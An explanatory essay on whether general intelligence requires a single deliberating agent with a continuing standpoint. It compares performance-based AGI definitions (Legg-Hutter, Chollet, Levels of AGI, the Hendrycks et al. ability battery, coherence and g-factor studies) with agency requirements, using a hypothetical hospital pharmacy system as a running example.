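# Does general intelligence require a single deliberating agent?

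## The question and the terms it turns on

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this ability at roughly the human level. Researchers disagree about what such a machine has to be like inside. Some hold that whether a machine is generally intelligent depends only on its results and the time, data and computation it uses to get them. Others hold that only a single agent that deliberates, resolves its own conflicts and keeps a continuing point of view could cope with an open environment. An open environment is one where nobody has listed the relevant objects, options and problems in advance.

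Two imagined systems help to show where the disagreement lies. One is an oracle, which has no aims of its own. It answers any question in medicine, law or engineering as well as an expert would, and does nothing between questions. The other runs a hospital pharmacy for a year. During that year a manufacturer stops making a common antibiotic, two departments send orders that the stock cannot cover, and the regulator changes the rules on substituting one drug for another. Nobody warns the pharmacy system about any of this or is there to ask it the right question at the right moment.

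Whether the oracle is generally intelligent depends partly on which tasks count. It could advise on any single shortage described to it, but running a pharmacy for a year is also a task, and the oracle cannot do that alone. A different question is whether the pharmacy system has to be one continuing agent. Human pharmacies stay open for decades while pharmacists work in shifts, retire and move away, and much of what carries over is in records and protocols. But each of those pharmacists is a deliberating person, so the comparison does not yet support either side.

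### Where the term AGI came from

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates his own use of the phrase to about 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel and Pennachin had passed over the older term "strong AI", partly because philosophers used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race.

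Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal of building broadly capable machines.

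People who use the term "artificial general intelligence" have never agreed on whether such a machine must govern itself. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) included the ability to solve varied and new problems, but also "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Later definitions compared in Scientific American differ in the same way. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind grades systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. The oracle could get a high grade on DeepMind's scale but could never meet OpenAI's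 definition, however good its answers, because it isn't autonomous.

### Four grades of agency

The word "agent" is no more settled. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that computer scientists have used it in incompatible ways since the 1970s, and that leading companies still do. OpenAI stresses finishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses a model's control over its own process and tools. Anyone who claims that general intelligence requires an agent therefore has to say what kind. Four grades of agent are enough to state the dispute, and the pharmacy example shows what each one adds.

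An agent in the minimal sense is anything that receives inputs and produces outputs that affect what it receives next. A reorder switch in the stockroom qualifies because it sends an order when the count of paracetamol falls below 200 boxes, and the delivery raises the count it registers next. A thermostat also qualifies, as does the oracle, since its answers influence what people ask it next. Gardner and Baulin (2025) point out in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that some broad formal definitions may even include soap bubbles. If "agent" had only this minimal meaning, both camps could accept that general intelligence needs one, and nothing interesting would follow.

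A goal-directed agent is a system whose behaviour is best explained by saying that it chooses actions for the outcomes they bring about. If the antibiotic supplier closes, the reorder switch keeps sending it orders, whereas a goal-directed system tries a second supplier, asks a neighbouring hospital to lend some stock, or proposes an equivalent drug to the doctors. It changes its actions to reach the same outcome, which is the evidence that it has a goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break the capacity into parts: the system represents its surroundings and its options, has goals or values, estimates how much each option would further them, and chooses on that basis. They give two examples of systems that have some of these parts without much intelligence: a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, and a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds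 a place to anchor on a reef. The contested question is whether general intelligence requires goal-directedness.

A planning agent is a goal-directed agent that settles on plans and lets them constrain its later choices. In March the pharmacy system learns that saline will be scarce until the autumn, so it sets aside 400 bags for emergency surgery and rations the rest. When a ward requests fifty more bags in April, the system treats the reserve as settled and checks only whether the remaining stock can cover the request. A system with goals but no plans would compare every possible use of those fifty bags, and would do so again at the next request. Planning therefore saves computation, which matters to any system with limited time and memory, and it lets the surgeons rely on the reserve when they schedule operations. But a plan can outlast the reasons for it, so a planning agent needs some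 way of noticing when to reconsider. Chai and Railton accordingly list planning and self-monitoring as a single capacity.

A deliberative subject is a planning agent that weighs reasons, settles conflicts among its aims and treats the result as its own decision. In May the head of the cancer ward orders the release of the fluid reserve for patients in chemotherapy. The hospital director has ordered that it stay with surgery, and a new rule forbids the substitute fluid that would have served both. The system's instructions are to follow prescribers, obey the director and protect the patients most at risk, and nobody has ranked them. A planner with a fixed scoring formula could compute an answer, but only because whoever wrote the formula had already ranked the instructions, knowingly or not. A deliberative subject has to work out which ranking it has reason to adopt. The decision is "its own"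 in the sense that the system can defend it when the surgeons object, applies the same ruling to the next similar case, and treats any later departure as either a mistake to correct or a change of mind to justify. A sceptic will say that this is just a planner with a longer formula, and much of the dispute about general intelligence is over whether the sceptic is right.

Chai and Railton would object to ranking agents on a single scale. They prefer to profile agents along many dimensions, including learning and autonomy, and an agent can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A driverless taxi, for example, plans its route with little supervision, but the passenger chooses the destination. The four grades set such differences aside to isolate one variable, how much practical organisation general intelligence requires.

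### Standpoint and its continuity

A standpoint is the one set of beliefs, aims and commitments from which a subject judges and acts. Suppose the purchasing part of the pharmacy system expects a saline delivery on Friday and cancels the backup order, while the dispensing part assumes the delivery won't arrive and turns patients away. Each part acts sensibly on the information it has, but together they leave the hospital with no backup order and untreated patients. The system has a single standpoint only if something reconciles the two expectations, so that purchasing and dispensing both act on the same view of the delivery.

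Continuity of standpoint means that a subject's earlier commitments bind its later choices unless it revises them for reasons. In May the system promises the surgeons that their reserve will stand until September. If it releases the bags in July because the manufacturer has recovered early, it has revised the commitment for a reason and its standpoint continues. If it releases them because a software update happened to shift its priorities, or because the promise dropped out of its records, continuity has failed, even if the July decision looks reasonable on its own.

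Good records help, but they are not enough for continuity of standpoint. A newly hired pharmacist can read a note of the promise and still wonder whether her predecessor's word binds her. Lassiter and Bent include "temporal coherence" among their five dimensions of agency, meaning that a system stays logically consistent across memory, context and intent. An observer could in principle check this from outside. Continuity of standpoint is a stronger condition because it also requires the earlier commitment to be the reason the later choice fits it. Two choices can match by luck or because the same formula produced both.

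### Three senses of "requires"

The statement that general intelligence requires a deliberating agent can express three different claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The definitional claim is that agency is part of what "general intelligence" means, so a system without it would not count as generally intelligent whatever it achieved. Goertzel and Pennachin come close to this claim when they include self-control in their description of AGI. Experiments cannot refute a definition, so critics can only argue that another definition is clearer or closer to what people care about. The main alternative is a performance-based definition, which depends only on what a system achieves and the resources it uses.

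The capability claim is that only an agent of the relevant grade can do some of the tasks that general intelligence covers. Because this is a claim about what is possible, a single counterexample would defeat it, such as a system that ran the pharmacy well for a year but lacked the organisation in question. Defenders of the claim have to say beforehand what would count as lacking that organisation. If they respond to every success by concluding that the system must have been a deliberating agent, they have tacitly returned to the definitional claim.

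The weaker, engineering claim is that other designs might work in principle, but in practice builders will reach general intelligence only by making agents, because of how training works, what it costs or what customers pay for. Chai and Railton give a reason to take this claim seriously. An agent can learn by acting, because the results can contradict its expectations. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. They also consider it an open question how far larger models and more data alone can produce reliable long-range planning. But even if a system learns by acting, the finished product need not be an agent. A chess engine that learned by playing can later advise a human player by rating positions, which is an oracle's job.

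People who confuse these claims can argue for a long time without disagreeing. One researcher cites the oracle's expert answers and concludes that general intelligence does not require agency. Another replies that the oracle would let the pharmacy run out of insulin by February. The first has shown that a system without goals can be very capable at one kind of task, and the second has named a task of another kind. Both could be right, and the question left between them is whether "general" covers the second kind. People also often conclude from the insulin example that general intelligence requires a deliberative subject with a standpoint of its own. The example supports only the lower grades, something that pursues goals and perhaps plans, and the stronger conclusion needs a separate argument.

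Gardner and Baulin question both the "necessity and optimality" of designing AI around agents. Evidence that agent-based designs waste computation would count against their optimality, and so against the engineering claim, but it would not affect the capability claim. Gardner and Baulin also think that words such as "belief" and "goal" obscure the mathematical operations inside a model. That may be true, but a system could meet the definition of a planning agent even if its makers never called it one.

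### Consciousness, bodies and moral status

Three other properties often enter the discussion but are not the one in dispute. The first is consciousness. Chai and Railton distinguish phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of sights, pains and pleasures, from access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action. A deliberative subject probably needs some access consciousness, since it has to notice that its aims conflict. It is a separate question whether the pharmacy system has any felt experience. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think existing AI agents have feelings, and they leave open whether human-like breadth of problem-solving would require them.

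Having a body is also a separate matter. Chai and Railton describe software in smart glasses that follows a task and gives guidance while the wearer does the physical work. The pharmacy system could run the department in much the same way, sending orders and messages while human staff handle the drugs. Mitchell observes in Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical skills once it became clear how badly machines handled objects, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

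The last term is moral status, which a being has when its treatment matters for its own sake. Most people think a newborn baby has moral status even though it cannot plan, and that a company lacks it even though it may plan for decades. A finding that general intelligence needs a deliberative subject would interest people who think about the moral status of machines, but it would not show whether machines have any.

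### Language models, instances and scaffolds

Most current AI agents are built on a language model, a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes by predicting the next piece of text, adding it and predicting again. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and these do not change in ordinary use. By itself, the model is closer to the oracle than to the pharmacy system, because it produces text only when a user or a program supplies text.

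An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances at once, all with identical parameters, but each has no access to the others' current text unless something passes it on. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and control flow. In the pharmacy, the scaffold might gather the stock levels, new orders and its own log every hour, then send them to the model with a request for the next action. If the model outputs a recommendation that the hospital buy from a second supplier, the scaffold places the order and records the outcome in the log.

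This scaffold repeatedly queries an oracle about what the pharmacy should do now, then carries out the answer. The two systems imagined at the start could therefore contain the same model, and any agency the pharmacy system has beyond the oracle's would come from the setup around that model. This makes it hard to say what "one continuing agent" refers to. Over the year, thousands of instances may take part, several at a time, and the hospital may switch to a newer model in June while keeping the same thread (the continuing task record). The agent might be the model, an instance, the thread or the whole system, and these begin and end at different times. Chai and Railton think the question of what an AI agent's "self" is, and what would make it one, is unsolved.

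## Definitions of general intelligence that count only performance

Under a performance-based definition, an evaluator doesn't need to decide whether "the agent" is the model, the instance, the thread or the whole pharmacy system. The evaluator chooses what to include in the system being tested, gives it tasks, and records how well it does and sometimes what resources it uses. These definitions differ over which tasks count, how to combine the results, and whether using more data and computation should count against the score. Some of these choices matter a good deal to the dispute about agency.

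### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the common features of experts' informal definitions and condensed them into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
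- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the next observation and reward, also on the basis of the history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment ever pays out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
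- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in. Many hypotheses usually fit what it has observed, and Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest. They therefore give simple environments more weight, which favours agents that do this.

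To see what the formula leaves out, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. (Real environments need far longer descriptions.) A planner keeps a single model of its surroundings, uses it to choose each action, and earns the following rewards.

| Complexity in bits | Weight | Expected reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
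| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.4 | 0.0125 |
| **Score** | | | **0.2875** |

The competing system is a dispatcher with three specialists. The dispatcher uses the first observation to identify the environment, then hands control to the specialist built for it. The specialists have separate memories and never exchange information. If they also score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the whole system scores 0.2875, the same as before. The dispatcher and its specialists count as one agent because together they form one rule that maps histories to actions.

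Legg and Hutter intended this. They place no limits on how the agent works inside, and their examples of π include a program that prints the digits of a fixed number and a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. They think intelligence needs a goal, since without one nobody could observe it. But they put the goal in the environment, as the reward signal, so the agent only has to act in ways that earn reward. The formula's "agent" is therefore an agent in the minimal sense at most. It receives the full history at every turn and has to reply with an action, just as the oracle did when the scaffold used it to run the pharmacy.

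But planning can raise the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small immediate reward, or climb for no immediate reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two turns, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, so an agent that looks two steps ahead does better than one that considers only the next reward, although a stored rule to climb every time would do equally well.

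The weights are the most disputable part of the formula. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that they give the simplest problems a very high share of the total. In the example above, an extra 0.1 of reward in the simplest environment adds as much to the score as an extra 0.8 in the most complex. A hospital pharmacy would take a very long program to describe, so its weight would be tiny, and even a large advantage there would barely change the score. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter note that changing it lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, but ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg-Hutter score as one of a family of measures that differ only in their weights. But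 no choice of weights would give the planner and the dispatcher different scores, because they earn the same reward in every environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter present the score as a definition that practical tests can approximate, and researchers still use it that way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score informally to describe a scale that runs from human-level machines upward. The report adds that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

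### Charging for data and computation

The formula has no term for the resources an agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, weighs every computable environment that fits its history and every future that might follow, and no computer could run it. A definition meant for real machines can account for resources by setting a limit on them or by dividing what a system achieves by what it used.

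*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a system as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a method of scoring, and a budget that limits computation, memory, samples, time and calls to outside tools. The agent is again a mapping from histories to actions, so the budget does not introduce a deliberating subject, but it does make internal organisation matter in practice. Three specialists with separate memories may not fit into a small machine, while a planner that reasons afresh about every request may be too slow for a busy ward. For any given machine and set of tasks, some program does at least as well as every other program the machine can run. Engineers would have to find out whether that program plans, delegates or looks up stored answers, and the answer could change when memory gets cheaper.

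Majumdar also argues that whether a system is general depends on the mix of tasks. Giving slightly more weight to tasks on which a system's performance drops sharply can disqualify it. Two evaluators who give different weights to running a pharmacy for a year could therefore disagree about whether the oracle is general without either being mistaken.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is the best-known argument for dividing performance by the knowledge and experience behind it. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and the generalization difficulty (how far the tasks go beyond what it has prepared for). He argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, developers can make a system do well on any number of tasks even if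 it hardly generalizes. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by experience, knowledge and structural priors.

Suppose two systems with the same initial knowledge learn to allocate beds in an unfamiliar kind of hospital ward. Both reach 90% accuracy, but one needs 20 practice cases and the other needs 2,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the system that needed 20 cases is much more intelligent.

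Chollet's definition requires a learner that lasts throughout training, because otherwise nothing would have improved in skill. But what lasts can be a set of parameters, a file of notes or a table of past cases. An evaluator could delete it after the test and the score would still be valid. The learner also doesn't have to make any commitment that binds its later choices, so it could satisfy the definition without having a standpoint.

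The Legg-Hutter score involves a longer-lived learner, since it adds up rewards from the first turn onward, including turns the agent wastes while it is still learning what to do. Genewein and colleagues apply this to language models. Because AIXI is a learning procedure, they compare it with a model's architecture and training method taken together, and they would score that combination over its whole lifetime. The finished model is only one product of it. A learner that includes a company's training run learns continually, but it is unlikely to be a subject with one point of view.

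### Levels of AGI and the separate scale for autonomy

*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Morris and colleagues, grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes "Emerging", the level below Competent, as somewhat better than an unskilled human. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso system, while the language models of 2024 reached only Emerging AGI. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean "Competent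 AGI".

Lassiter and Bent say that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this scheme because it treats generality as either present or absent, and would prefer five levels based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. This change measures breadth more finely but does not alter how the scheme treats agency.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, so a system can reach a high level of capability while a person directs every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports this separation with an example in which the user's role changes through five levels while the model, tools and surroundings stay the same. A hospital could similarly let its pharmacy system place orders alone or make it wait for approval, without changing the system's ability to choose a good order.

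That is a sound reason for rating autonomy and capability separately, but autonomy here means working without a user's involvement. The stockroom's reorder switch works without anyone's involvement but does not deliberate. A pharmacist whose manager signs off every order still weighs reasons and settles conflicts. So we cannot tell from a system's autonomy rating whether it is a deliberative subject, and rating the two separately leaves open whether only a deliberative subject could reach the highest levels of capability.

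### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a system must score 100% to count as an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests to assess two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

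| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

None of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience. Its tasks include recalling the gist of a story, linking previously unrelated things, and consistently applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. The corrections task comes closest to continuity of standpoint, because in July the pharmacy system should likewise keep its promise to the surgeons without a reminder. But a system could pass by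 storing a rule and following it, without treating the rule as its own commitment or recognizing when there was good reason to drop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also test planning, as one of several reasoning skills, and define it as devising a sequence of actions to reach a specific goal. A system can get full marks for a plan that it never has to follow, so the battery tests one skill that a planning agent needs, but not whether the system lets its plans constrain its actions.

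Genewein and colleagues report that, since those tests, AI systems have ported a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. The 57% score is therefore a poor guide to what the systems of 2026 can do. But these achievements can't be converted into scores for the ten abilities, because a model with no lasting memory of its own might still finish a long programming job by using notes stored by its scaffold.

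### What the definitions state about agency

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares five families of AGI definitions on criteria that include autonomy. A definition gets a high mark for autonomy if it states clearly whether a system must set its own goals, must not, or can do so to some degree. Because the mark is for clarity, a definition that plainly counted answering prompts as enough would also get a high mark.

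Only *Levels of AGI* gets a high mark, because it puts autonomy on a separate scale. Popular claims that a machine is an AGI once it beats people at most cognitive tasks get a low mark because they don't mention autonomy. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet get a middling mark. A reader can infer that neither requires a system to set its own goals, but neither specifies whether answering prompts well would be enough.

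OpenAI's charter, the example of an economic definition, also gets a middling mark, because replacing a worker implies some autonomy without specifying how much. This seems a little harsh, since the charter describes "highly autonomous systems", though it leaves open whether such systems choose their own goals. The economic family is the only one of the five that leans towards requiring an agent, and even it would require only independent work. None of the five requires a system to settle conflicts among its aims and treat the result as its own decision.

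Aguilera Briones then applies the families of definitions to the claim that existing systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family that counts task performance could support this claim. Under the economic family, the claim needed evidence about labour that nobody had supplied, and the other three families did not support it. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so these verdicts do not apply to later systems. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, sorted them and assigned all the marks alone, and acknowledges that independent raters have not yet checked them. Still, better test results would not remove the split among the verdicts while people use "AGI" for different achievements.

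A performance-based definition can also unintentionally imply that an intelligent system has interests of some kind. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six kinds of definition and finds prediction the most promising basis for comparing humans with machines. But prediction alone does not explain how an intelligent being benefits from its forecasts, so Chen adds the ability to benefit from them as a second part of the definition. An oracle that predicts the saline shortage has the first ability, but the hospital gets the benefit. To say that the oracle also benefits, Chen would need some account of what is good or bad for an oracle.

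### Even abilities, correlated abilities and a single subject

Two other lines of work use terms that suggest unity, such as "coherence." In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a plain average lets strengths make up for failures. A system with full marks in nine of the ten abilities and zero in the last would score 90%. The average can therefore make a lopsided system look closer to AGI than it is, although Hendrycks and colleagues would not wrongly count such a system as AGI, because they require 100%.

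Fourati's remedy is to combine the marks with a generalized mean. For n abilities with marks s, it is ((1/n) × the sum of s^p)^(1/p), where a lower p gives more influence to the weakest marks. A system with marks of 80 and 20 in two abilities scores 50 at p = 1 (the ordinary average), 40 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), and 32 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). A system with 50 in both abilities scores 50 at every p. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls this average a coherence score. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

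These numbers depend heavily on how the zeros for memory storage are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean of all ten abilities zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would give nearly 40%. In support of GPT-5's score of 24%, Fourati notes that it is closer than the plain average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles based on Chollet's ideas, where two versions of the model solved about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests have no common scale.

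"Coherence" here means that a system's abilities are at similar levels. A dispatcher with ten excellent specialists that never communicate with each other would score 100%, while a deaf mathematician whose beliefs, aims and commitments were in perfect order would score far lower.

The other line of work concerns correlations between test scores. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among test-takers. For 19 models on five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one combination accounted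 for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60% in tests of people.

Krakauer also found a decline on four benchmarks, where the share rose to 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell to 64% after developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm that a second factor had appeared.

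Even the 90% has several possible explanations. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, developers train different models on overlapping internet text, and companies work to improve scores on benchmarks they already know. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, which is a pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause the pattern. Some psychologists accept that the pattern exists in people but deny that any single capacity causes it.

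Having a single capacity would still not make a system a single subject. A general factor describes differences among many test-takers, so nobody could calculate one from a single system's scores, whereas having one standpoint is a fact about a single system. Suppose an engineer built 19 dispatchers and gave each a bigger budget than the last, so that all its specialists improved together. Their scores would show a very strong general factor, but the specialists inside each dispatcher would still share no beliefs, aims or commitments. If a strong general factor indicated a unified subject, Krakauer's figures would imply that language models are more unified than people.

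## The case that intelligence needs no autonomy

Most performance-based definitions of intelligence leave out agency without justification. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend the omission in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* commentary by four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego. Their main conclusion is that current language models already have general intelligence, so they had to explain why a system that waits for instructions should count.

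### From behaviour to general intelligence

The argument starts by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes the fuller version, which requires sufficient breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold for "sufficient". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they instead point to people, who clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which clearly lack it however well they calculate.

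The blog post *Turing cycles* objects that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. This matters for agency because the people we treat as clear cases of general intelligence can both solve problems and decide which problems to work on. Comparing a machine with them can't by itself show which of these abilities makes them generally intelligent.

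Chen and colleagues next drop requirements that people themselves don't meet. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that general intelligence in the commentary's sense doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In 2025 other researchers at the university ran a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers.

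The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. We infer that a colleague is intelligent from how she talks and solves problems, without looking inside her head, and our confidence grows as the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to language models, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

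The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous with an objection that Ned Block had developed in 1981. In Block's example, a machine only looks up its replies in a table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation. The machine would pass any test by keyboard, yet we would credit the intelligence to whoever wrote the table. Such a table is physically impossible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants this but thinks the table's size is irrelevant, because the example shows that a machine can give correct outputs without being intelligent.

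He is right that the table would count as generally intelligent if the term just meant "produces the right outputs". But the table is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from evidence, because evidence only has to make the rival explanations unlikely. Since nobody can store an answer to everything, a system that does well on questions nobody has prepared for must be working out at least some of its answers. Genewein and colleagues list such results from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that software can check line by line. Some of these results may turn out to be wrong or less original than they seem, but a table of stored replies is a poor explanation for them. Salvaggio's complaint that using the same tests to build and to judge a system is circular is a good reason to distrust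 a familiar test, but a weaker reason to distrust the solution of an open problem.

Maudlin also argues that a sound inference has to use everything we know, including how the system came about. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer. When a language model answers well, we know that a large team of engineers built it to produce such text. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that we have no need to suppose that language models are intelligent, because the statistical optimisation of token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one) is already a sufficient explanation of what they do.

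Saying that a model "predicts the next token" describes its task but doesn't explain how it does it. Predicting the last line of a new proof may require working out the proof. A physiologist could explain a chess player's move in terms of nerve cells, and the move could still be clever. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that researchers do not yet understand why these systems turned out so capable.

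Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, support the sceptics with an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. So models can match people's verdicts while judging in a different and sometimes worse way. This is a good reason to test models on uncertain cases, though overconfidence doesn't mean that a person lacks general intelligence.

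Neither the table nor the experiment shows that intelligence requires agency. If Maudlin's table replaced the language model in the pharmacy's scaffold, the combination could run the pharmacy for a year, and Maudlin would presumably still deny that it was intelligent. His objection is a reason to care about what happens inside a system, but it doesn't show that the system must contain a deliberating subject.

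### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task, but they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They add that the presence of both intelligence and autonomy in people is no reason to think that one requires the other, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

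Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous who stresses that he is no expert, finds this argument much too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. If so, the oracle isn't generally intelligent, and describing it doesn't show that it is. Conner also suspects that the commentary moves from "intelligence" to "general intelligence" without justification in its other examples, such as an alien that communicates only by radio. We might call the alien intelligent without accepting that it is generally intelligent.

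Another commenter, Daniel Story, notices a related problem. The commentary defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismisses as bias the objection that some of those tasks need a body. A critic could raise the same objection about tasks that need initiative, such as running the pharmacy for a year.

Chen and colleagues could reply that having an ability is different from tending to use it. Suppose someone asks the oracle what the hospital pharmacy should aim for this month. It predicts from the supply figures that saline will run short, and proposes a reserve for emergency surgery. It has formed a suitable goal in a new situation, so it has the ability that Conner describes. It has no tendency to raise the matter first, but a clock that sends the same question every morning would make up for that. Conner could answer that noticing when something needs attention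 is itself a cognitive ability. The morning question works only if the records sent with it contain signs of the shortage, so somebody has to decide what to record. But the oracle can help with that too, if someone asks it what else the pharmacy should measure.

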